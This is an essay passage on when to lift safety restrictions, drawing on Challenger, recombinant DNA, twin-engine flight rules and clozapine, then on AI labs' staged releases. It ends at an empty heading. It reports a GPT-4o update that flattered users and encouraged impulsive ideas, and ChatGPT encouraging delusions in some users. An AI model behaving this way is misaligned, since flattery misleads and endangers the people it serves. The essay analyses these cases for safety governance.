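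Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that the bridge should carry without damage, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The booster's design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand what was happening and had no grounds for assuming that it wouldn't be worse on the next flight. Officials had a formula for predicting the damage, but they had fitted it to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

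The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from the design, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before it, so nobody has to defend the total departure from the original design.

The same thing happened to the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA had apparently begun by requiring two sample engines to each run twice that long without failure. It then applied the rule to separate parts, because it replaced them so often. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked, NASA dropped the factor of two and limited all such blades to 1,375 seconds of running at full power, which was when the earliest known crack had appeared. Finally, some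 argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but nobody had shown that they always would.

He also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The flight record could not have supported the managers' figure. All 24 flights before Challenger's last launch had returned safely, which by the rule of three showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight.

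A criterion for lifting a mitigation should list in advance the observations that would count against lifting it, including surprises that do no harm. People who lift mitigations responsibly also rely on past success, but they say beforehand what would count as failure. If someone had asked NASA's engineers before the first shuttle flight how much seal erosion they would accept, they would have said none, and the first eroded seal would have counted as a failed test. Anyone who later wants to relax the criterion should have to compare the new version with the original, not just with last year's.

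### Who should decide

The company that runs a deployment usually pays for the mitigations, collects the data and understands the system best. It also has the most to gain from lifting the mitigations. Suppose each dangerous request that gets past the narrower filter does $20,000 of expected harm, of which the company would bear $2,000. Adopting the filter saves $15,984 a month but leaves society about $4,000 a month worse off. A company that counts the full saving but only its own share of the harm sees a gain of about $14,000 a month, so its staff could be honest about the evidence and still make the wrong decision.

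Clinical trials separate these roles. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, says that an independent committee should ideally assess the results as they accumulate, under rules the investigators have set in the trial protocol. Another reason to keep interim results from the people running a trial, according to Pocock, is that a promising but inconclusive trend can change how they behave. For the filter, the company could supply the logs and write the safety case, while an outside reviewer draws the sample of disagreements, checks the labels and decides whether the results meet the criterion. The reviewer has to draw the sample because the company could leave out awkward cases.

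Even an independent decision-maker should have to publish its reasons when it overrules its reviewers or departs from the written criterion, whether it lifts a restriction or keeps it. The FDA doesn't profit from drug sales, yet HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified problems with three of the 24 drugs it reviewed. The agency approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers, and in two cases it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three have since left the market. The third, eteplirsen, was still on sale after eight years without confirmatory evidence that it works, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. Patients and companies can put heavy pressure on a regulator to lift a restriction. A regulator can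 also be too cautious, because people blame it far more often for harm it allowed than for benefits it delayed.

Restoring a mitigation should require fewer parties to agree than lifting it. If the company and the reviewer must both agree to lift a mitigation, either should be able to restore it alone and argue about it afterwards. Restoring it does little harm if the alarm is false, and it prevents the company from keeping a dangerous change in place while it disputes the evidence.

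The outside party can never be sure that it has seen everything, so it also needs a rule for missing data. Accelerated drug approval offers a precedent. Tibau and colleagues found that the drugs with the greatest benefits tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest, and they advise doctors and patients to treat delay as a warning. A reviewer can do the same when a company is slow to hand over its logs. A company has good reason to produce data that would support lifting the mitigation, so if it misses the deadline, the mitigation should stay or come back.

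## Restrictions lifted in biology, aviation and medicine

Regulators tightly restricted laboratory work with recombinant DNA, twin-engine airliner flights over oceans, and the schizophrenia drug clozapine, then relaxed the restrictions as evidence accumulated. In all three well-documented cases, people feared a rare and deadly failure. The evidence came from very different sources, and some of it was much better than the rest.

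### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result, *recombinant DNA*, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reports that SV40 caused tumours in mice and hamsters, and that some scientists feared the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and cause cancer. Berg dropped the experiment.

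In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. They suspected that these experiments might be dangerous. They had no evidence for this, but nobody could yet rule it out.

The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind containment barriers. They wrote that "the standards of protection should be greater at the beginning" and should change as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed. Deployment under mitigations rests on the same argument.

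The statement matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Berg and colleagues also recommended biological barriers, meaning bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and said researchers should test these rigorously before relying on them. They said some experiments should wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that might make something harmful. They called their risk levels interim and listed open questions, such as how well ordinary laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA would help them.

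The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs), and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside special laboratory conditions, and an EK3 strain also had to pass tests in animals or people. Researchers could use a lower level of one kind of containment if they used a higher level of the other. Random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain.

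A ten-litre culture can hold about 10 trillion bacteria, so if one in 100 million survived a spill, 100,000 would still be alive. That is one reason to limit the volume as well as weaken the strain.

By 1978, researchers had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, and nobody had reported any harm. This record was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 250 studies without harm show only that fewer than about 1.2% of such studies cause harm. Containment would also have hidden much of the hazard, and a cancer that took 20 years to develop would not yet have appeared.

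Most of the useful evidence came from separate experiments. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within days. Samuel Formal, an army microbiologist, tried to make K-12 cause disease by adding genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery, but failed. Infectious disease specialists heard about his result at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. That same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes are interrupted by sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so random pieces of animal DNA were less likely to produce a working protein in *E. coli* than people had assumed.

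The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH and their colleagues put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. They worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and published the results in 1979. No mouse caught polyoma from live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. When the researchers joined two copies end to end and put them into a virus that infects bacteria, some of the injected mice became infected, though polyoma itself infected mice far more readily.

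A test like this can expose a few animals to a very large number of bacteria. Suppose 50 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. The rule of three puts the chance of infection below 6% per mouse and, if each bacterium acts independently, below about 1 in 17 billion per bacterium. No realistic number of laboratory accidents could provide as much evidence. But the result applies directly only to the one virus and the one kind of bacterium tested.

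In December 1978, before publication, the NIH exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment required for most others. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. In 1980 it let researchers do most K-12 experiments at P1, and in 1981 it exempted most of them. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee rejected this in 1982 and kept binding rules for the more dangerous experiments.

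Critics thought the NIH had moved too fast. The biologists Jonathan King and Richard Goldstein complained that the published summary of the Falmouth workshop was misleading. The participants had agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, but not that it was unlikely to pass its new DNA to hardier gut bacteria. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in 1979 that the polyoma tests had left some risks unexamined and that a few of the results were positive. The historian Susan Wright later argued that competition had shaped the scientific consensus. American biologists feared falling behind foreign laboratories, new companies wanted to sell the products, and members of Congress were proposing laws that most researchers wanted to avoid.

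The objection about gut bacteria was sound, because K-12's weakness offers little protection if the DNA can move to a stronger host. The NIH was also poorly placed to judge, since it funded the research it regulated and many of its advisers came from the field. The NIH's experiments supported relaxing the rules for K-12 much more strongly than for other organisms. Still, the decision has held up. An American company began selling human insulin made by *E. coli* in 1982, and nobody has traced an epidemic or a cancer of the kind feared in 1974 to this research.

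### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

An airliner with two engines can fly safely on one, but over an ocean the second engine could fail before the aircraft reaches an airport. From 1953, American rules therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The rule dated from the age of piston engines, which failed far more often than jets. It forced twins to take long detours across the Atlantic and kept them off many Pacific routes, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines and burned more fuel.

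The 60-minute limit shortened the flight on one engine after a failure, but it didn't make failures less frequent. Engineers could therefore measure how often engines shut down in flight while the limit was still in force, because an engine behaves much the same an hour from an airport as three hours from one. When the Boeing 767 entered service in 1982, airlines flew it on ordinary routes, and mechanics and pilots recorded each shutdown.

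In 1985, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published criteria for extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS) up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended them to 180 minutes. An aircraft and engine combination qualified for 120 minutes if its engines shut down no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet, and for 180 minutes if they shut down no more than about 0.02 times. The limit is 0.01 for flights beyond 180 minutes, which the FAA made generally available in 2007.

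The rate had to fall as the distance grew because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines fails on an eight-hour flight that is always at the maximum distance from an airport is 2 × 8 × 0.00005, or 1 in 1,250. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.00005, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that both fail is therefore 1 in 12.5 million.

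| Maximum diversion | Highest permitted rate, per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines independently |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million flights |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million flights |

The risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate. An aircraft whose engines fail half as often could therefore fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk, but regulators allowed much less than that.

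Nobody could have confirmed these figures by waiting for double failures. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 1 in 52 million would take about 156 million flights without a double failure. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, and by counting them regulators were in effect counting accident precursors, as nuclear engineers do. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine hours of experience across the world fleet, in which an engine type with a shutdown rate at the 120-minute limit would have about 12 shutdowns.

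The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but a single mistake can stop them both. A third engine does not protect against a mistake made on every engine. In 1983, mechanics left the seals off parts in all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The engines lost their oil soon after take-off from Miami, and the crew managed to restart one and land.

The FAA therefore approved each airline as well as each type of aircraft. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. It had to track oil consumption, do a special check of the aircraft before each long flight, train its crews for diversions, and plan around weather at the airports they might need. It also had to keep one mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines during a single maintenance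 visit. Fire protection in the cargo hold had to last for the whole diversion plus a safety margin.

The FAA can also shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or withdraw its permission if its engines shut down too often. Under the 2007 rules, the airline must first investigate and report to the FAA if its shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 minutes, or 0.02 beyond that. Investigating first is sensible because a small fleet can exceed the limit by chance. Suppose 20 twin-engine aircraft each fly 4,000 hours a year with engines that meet the 0.02 standard. They will average 3.2 shutdowns a year, but there is a 22% chance of five or more, which would put the airline above the 0.03 limit.

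In April 2018, the FAA used its power to cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. Engineers had found cracked compressor blades in some of these engines, and feared that if one engine failed, running the other hard for a long time could break its blades too. The first failure would then make the second more likely, which undermines the calculation above. The restriction was back in force almost at once, though airlines had to reroute flights or use other aircraft.

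Boeing also showed that testing could replace some of the airline service normally required before approval. Before the 777 entered service in 1995, Boeing flew one aircraft on 1,000 test flights that imitated airline use, and the FAA allowed the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport from its first day in service. European regulators required their airlines to fly it for a year with a 120-minute limit first. The 777's later record supports the FAA's decision, although the European rule was the safer choice on the evidence available in 1995.

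Twin-engine aircraft have since replaced larger aircraft on most long ocean routes. The closest call came in August 2001, when an Air Transat Airbus with 306 people on board leaked fuel over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted mismatched parts. The crew fed fuel from the intact side into the leak, both engines stopped, and the aircraft glided to the Azores. Everyone survived. This risk had not shown up in the shutdown rates because the cause was a maintenance error followed by a handling error.

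### Clozapine

Clozapine works for many people with schizophrenia whom other drugs don't help. In the trial that led to its American approval, 30% of such patients improved on clozapine, compared with 4% on another drug. But in a small share of patients, clozapine destroys most of the neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Patients with this condition, called severe neutropenia or *agranulocytosis*, can die of an ordinary infection.

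In 1975, soon after clozapine went on sale in Finland, authorities there discovered that it could cause agranulocytosis. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* gives the final count as ten cases, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000 patients. Estimates from other countries at the time put the risk at only 0.027%. Later studies with regular blood tests found a much higher risk. In an American study described in *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, it was 0.8% in the first year. Doctors outside Finland had apparently missed or failed to report the great majority of cases before systematic testing began.

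Manufacturers withdrew clozapine in most countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 for the most difficult cases, on condition that patients had a weekly blood test. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to join a registry, and pharmacists could dispense the drug only if the test had been done, a rule that became known as "no blood, no drug". The tests protected patients and also produced data on the drug's risk. Unlike the results of many confirmatory trials, this data came in steadily, with each prescription.

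According to a briefing document the FDA (2024) prepared for its advisers, by 1997 the registry covered 96,821 American patients, some of them followed for five and a half years.

| Time since starting clozapine | Severe cases per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 |

Even the last figure is roughly 30 to 70 times the rate in the general population. The risk peaked in the third month, at 29.1 per 1,000 patient-years.

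The share of severe cases that were fatal also fell. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before testing was widespread, 35% were fatal. Of 585 American cases under weekly testing, 18 or 19 (about 3%) were fatal, compared with about 205 expected at the earlier rate. Testing probably did not account for the whole difference, since the early reports may have included too many of the worst cases and doctors became better at treating severe neutropenia. Even so, a drop this large is good evidence that finding cases early saves lives.

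#### How the testing was relaxed

The low rates after six months did not show what would happen without tests, because doctors had been stopping the drug when a patient's white cells began to fall. Novartis, the manufacturer, projected 3.6 severe cases per 1,000 patient-years if all testing ended after six months, about five times the rate measured between six months and two years. If every patient with a milder drop had gone on to a severe one, the figure would have been 5.2. Novartis pointed out that two other drugs, with rates of 3 and at least 8, were sold without compulsory tests.

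The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after the first year. The agency was more cautious and waited nine years before relaxing the weekly schedule. In 1998 it reduced the tests to every two weeks after six months of treatment, and in 2005 to every four weeks after a year.

Most countries also made doctors stop clozapine after even a mild fall in neutrophils, so hardly anyone could observe what happened to patients who continued. Ingimarsson, MacCabe and colleagues could study the question in Iceland because its rules were looser (*Neutropenia and agranulocytosis during treatment of schizophrenia with clozapine versus other antipsychotics*, 2016). A large review of studies found that 75% of mild cases did not become severe (cited in Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, 2025). In 2015, the FDA lowered the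 counts at which treatment had to pause and let some patients restart after a severe episode. It also set separate limits for people whose neutrophil counts are naturally low, many of them of African descent, who had often been refused the drug for no good reason.

The FDA merged six manufacturers' registries into one programme in the same year, and the new system worked badly. In 2016, the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if pharmacists insisted on a current test result in the system. The agency decided not to enforce that requirement, and from November 2021 it stopped enforcing most of the others.

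#### The patients who went without

Stopping a needed drug, or never starting it, is also dangerous. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while the FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million had treatment-resistant schizophrenia, so only about 12% to 18% were getting the one drug approved for their condition. Another trial studied patients at high risk of suicide. Within two years, 24% of those on clozapine had attempted suicide or gone into hospital to prevent it, compared with 32% of those on a different drug.

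The programme was only partly to blame. Clozapine has other serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart and severe constipation, and many doctors have little experience with it. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed it, nearly 60% said the safety requirements had delayed their patients' treatment. But 77% considered the blood tests clinically necessary, and about two thirds thought the benefits of the testing rules outweighed the drawbacks.

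The FDA had also said that full enforcement could delay or deny treatment to more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) replaced this claim with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. The new figure is more reliable, but it doesn't show how many patients would have gone without the drug under full enforcement, because some doctors would presumably have filed the missing paperwork.

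#### The decision to end the programme

The FDA's review relied most on a study of 6,488 people in the health system for American military veterans who began taking clozapine between 1999 and 2023 (FDA, 2024). About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. The rate fell from 9.6 per 1,000 patient-years in the first three months to about one per 1,000 from the second year to the fifth, and it stayed above zero after that. Reviewers attributed one death definitely to clozapine's effect on white blood cells and could not rule out the same cause in another.

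These patients were mostly older men, and around 70% of those who stayed on the drug for six months were tested roughly weekly over that time. Two other studies found less frequent testing, with medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month in the first six months, when there should have been about four. In both, about 37% of patients had no recorded test shortly before starting the drug. The FDA found few deaths despite these gaps, and admitted that it did not know how much the programme contributed to the testing that did take place.

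In November 2024, the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the compulsory training and the reporting of test results were no longer necessary. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that most of the advisers trusted doctors to follow the label's instructions, as they do with other dangerous drugs. The dissenter, whom Healio (2024) names as the psychiatrist Walter Dunn, saw a case for a simpler programme covering only the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

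Zuckerman (2024) raised the best objection in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Joint Advisory Committee Meeting*. Some universities had followed the requirements fully even though nobody enforced them, so their behaviour was poor evidence of what they would do if the requirements were lifted.

In February 2025 the FDA told doctors and pharmacists that it no longer expected them to take part in the clozapine programme, and it formally ended the programme on 13 June. This removed the check on whether patients had been tested. The FDA (2025) still recommends the same schedule of tests and keeps the warning on the label. It did not conclude that clozapine had become safer or that testing was useless.

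That check also supplied the data for the registry. The briefing document warned that ending the reporting requirement would "essentially also remove the patient registry", so the agency gave up both a safeguard and a way to measure the risk. It can still use insurance claims, hospital records and voluntary reports, but these are less complete. Dunn's proposal would have kept collecting registry data for the period in which most cases occur, and it fitted the evidence better than full removal. Full removal is easier to defend as a way of getting the drug to more people.

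#### Europe's different choice

European regulators made the tests less frequent at about the same time but kept them compulsory. AIFA's *Clozapine* (2025), a letter to doctors published by the Italian medicines agency, sets out the new schedule: weekly tests for 18 weeks, then monthly until the end of the first year, every 12 weeks in the second year, and once a year after two years without neutropenia.

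The letter cites a study of more than 26,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand. Among patients new to the drug, the chance of neutropenia serious enough to stop treatment peaked at 0.128% a week in the ninth week and fell to about 0.001% a week by two years. Weekly testing would find about one case per 780 tests at the peak, and monthly testing would find about one per 23,000 after two years. Each test is equally burdensome at both points, but a test at the peak is about 30 times as likely to find a case, so frequent testing is easier to justify early on.

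The European regulator also had evidence from patients who were tested less often. David Taylor of South London and Maudsley, a London hospital trust, says his group showed that testing every 12 weeks is safe and that the regulator used this evidence. Such data is more useful than a low rate of harm under monthly tests, because it includes any harm that monthly tests would have prevented.

Long-term clozapine patients still face some risk. Verdoux and colleagues cite a Finnish study in favour of relaxing the rules. In that study, patients who had taken clozapine for more than four and a half years still had about four times the odds of agranulocytosis as people who had taken other antipsychotics for one to two years. A yearly blood test will miss most such cases because white cell counts can collapse within weeks, so European patients must have an immediate test if they develop signs of infection.

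#### What happened afterwards

The first study of the American change, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026), measured prescribing in the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New prescriptions rose gradually after February 2025, from about 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patient-months.

The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose only because the number of patients in the calculation fell by about two fifths. The average number of new prescriptions also fell, from 154 a month to 140. If the patients who dropped out of the data were mostly people unlikely to start clozapine, the rate would have risen even if doctors had prescribed as before. Preusch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that ending the programme caused the increase.

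They did not measure neutropenia, and a rise in deaths would be hard to detect. In the research that Verdoux and colleagues reviewed, about one in 7,700 clozapine users died from agranulocytosis. If ending the programme doubled that rate, researchers would need complete records for about 75,000 new patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### How the cases compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Twin-engine flights | Clozapine |
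|---|---|---|---|
| How fast harm would show | Days for an infection, decades for a cancer | Minutes to hours | Usually weeks or months |
| What people could count | No cases, only results in test animals and volunteers | Engine shutdowns | Blood tests, severe cases and deaths |
| Main source of evidence | Separate experiments | Ordinary flights under the old limit | Treatment under compulsory testing |
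| Restoring the restriction | Easy in laboratories, useless against an escaped organism | Quick, as in 2018 | Possible, but someone would have to rebuild the registry |
| First major relaxation | 2.5 years after the guidelines | 32 years after the 60-minute rule | 9 years after approval |
| Later landmark | Most K-12 work exempt after 5 years | 180 minutes after 35 years | Compulsory programme ended after 36 years |

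Restrictions on recombinant DNA were lifted fastest, even though people had the least direct evidence about its harms and the least ability to undo a mistake. This is partly because a good laboratory experiment can answer in months a question that would take decades of use to answer. Regulators were also less cautious about twin-engine airliners than the 32-year wait for permission to fly farther suggests, because for much of that time few of these planes could have crossed an ocean economically.

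Influence probably mattered too. The biologists who had to work in P3 laboratories also advised the NIH, and airlines and manufacturers could press their case with the FAA. People with severe schizophrenia had far less influence. The registry had shown by 1997 that their risk fell steeply after six months of treatment, but they had to wait until 2005 for monthly tests, and the American schedule still recommends those tests for as long as a patient takes the drug.

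Twin-engine flight is the best model of the three for lifting a restriction in steps. Each engine shutdown provided evidence without killing anyone, regulators could measure the shutdown rate under the old limit, and they tied each extension to a number they could keep checking. Self-driving cars share some of these advantages, since minor crashes are common and companies can limit where the cars drive. A technology whose first visible failure might be a catastrophe is closer to recombinant DNA, where the case for relaxing the rules rested on experiments that could safely cause the failure on a small scale.

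These are also three well-known successes, which makes them a biased sample. By the calculation behind the rule of three, three good outcomes in three attempts would show only that the failure rate is below 63%, even if the cases had been picked at random, which they were not. Suppose half of all relaxations turn out badly, but a success is three times as likely as a failure to become a standard example. Three standard examples would then all be successes 42% of the time. A fair sample would include restrictions that regulators lifted too early and restrictions they never lifted even though the danger had gone. The latter are harder to find because nobody collects evidence on them.

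## How AI developers have used the argument

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. The company withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, though nobody knew how likely this was. It published the smallest of four versions immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full one in November.

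By then OpenAI had some evidence about the full model's risks. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version published in August. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

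The survey was the most useful of these findings because it directly compared the next release with the previous one. The lack of visible misuse was weak evidence, since people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. If there had been three propaganda campaigns and outsiders had a 10% chance of noticing each one, there was a 73% chance they would have missed all three. The restriction had also become mostly ineffective in August, when two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model. That was a good reason to lift the restriction, but it wasn't evidence that the hazard was small.

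### Learning from users

From 2020, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where it could see how people used the model and cut off those who abused it. In late 2021 it ended the waiting list for GPT-3, citing progress on its safeguards. OpenAI had worried most about disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not foreseen. One common abuse was spam for dubious medical products. GPT-3 is the best early example of premise 2, because its use revealed harms that analysis had missed.

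When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and "learning from deployment". More than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour beforehand. The company held back the model's ability to interpret images and first tried it with Be My Eyes, a service that describes pictures to blind people. The trial grew from about 200 users to 16,000 before OpenAI offered the feature widely that September. It also revealed a drawback of one mitigation, because blind users wanted descriptions of people's faces, which OpenAI had restricted to protect privacy.

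By early 2025, OpenAI had made iterative deployment its general approach to safety, on the disputed assumption that lessons from one model carry over to the next. On 25 April that year, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive ones, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users had liked it in a trial. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. OpenAI recalled the update quickly, which limited the harm. But the trial had measured approval, and flattery raises approval, so a larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Croy's objection applies here because OpenAI had not known what to measure.

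### A precaution that stayed

Anthropic used the argument more explicitly in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of the company's earlier models had needed only ASL-2.

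Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic described the main measures:

- Filters called Constitutional Classifiers read each request and answer as they arrive, and block a narrow class of dangerous weapons information.
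- Further monitoring, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters, help the company find weaknesses. It then trains new filters on similar attacks.
- More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice.

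Anthropic wrote that if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". This outlines a criterion for lifting the protections, but Anthropic did not specify what evidence it would need or when it would decide. The evidence would have had to come mostly from further tests of the model's abilities, because Anthropic could learn more about the filters than about the hazard by observing use with the filters in place.

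Anthropic never lifted the protections. Its later models were more capable, so it soon no longer mattered whether Opus 4 had needed them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, promises to keep the protections "equally or more robust" over time. The company did adjust the filters, and in September 2025 it reported that they raised half as many false alarms as when Opus 4 came out. Reducing false alarms is sensible, but judging the change also requires an estimate of how many additional dangerous requests the new filters miss.

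Eight days before the release, and before the protections took effect, Anthropic relaxed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This is plausible, but it rested on analysis rather than evidence from deployment, and a company invites suspicion when it narrows a standard just before having to meet it.

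### Relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions

OpenAI published much less evidence when it announced in October 2025 that it would relax restrictions on ChatGPT. It had made ChatGPT more cautious about mental health after reports that the chatbot had encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts in some users. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the serious problems, had new tools, and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. His reason was a real drawback of the restrictions, which made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for the many people without such problems.

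OpenAI published figures 13 days later. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the newest model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work.

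The improvement is encouraging, but the figures are not enough to tell whether relaxing the restrictions was safe. They measure how common the conversations were and how the model answered in tests, not what happened to the people afterwards. The test could also miss changes that matter at this scale. With 1,000 conversations, chance alone can move a score of 91% up or down by nearly two percentage points. If looser rules made the answers worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million people, that would affect 12,000 people a week.

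Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had given no comparison with earlier months, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was shrinking. The objection is strong because OpenAI had the earlier conversations and could have measured them in the same way to publish a trend before it announced the change.

### Restricted releases in 2026

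By the end of 2025, computer hacking had joined biological weapons as a main concern. In December, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a model of its most capable class, Mythos, by February 2026, before its safeguards against hacking were ready. It first gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences, then opened it to the public in June with safeguards in place.

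Anthropic announced in April that it would first try its new hacking safeguards on a less capable model. This solves part of the problem that mitigations hide the hazard, because real attackers test the filters and the developer learns which attacks get through, while the model is too weak to do the worst harm. It is still uncertain whether the same filters will hold when attackers have more to gain from getting past them.

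Unlike a drug trial, the restricted release also reduced the hazard, because partners found and repaired flaws that attackers could otherwise have used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the four months helped many companies prepare before powerful hacking systems became widely available. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the wait as one of several costly decisions the company had made for safety. Even with wider access, the public gets the version with broad filters, and only vetted users get the more permissive one.

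OpenAI had a comparable case with its model Astra. In August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September after more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to receive the rating, which required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI added mitigations because of evidence from tests rather than from customers.

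### A failure and two pauses

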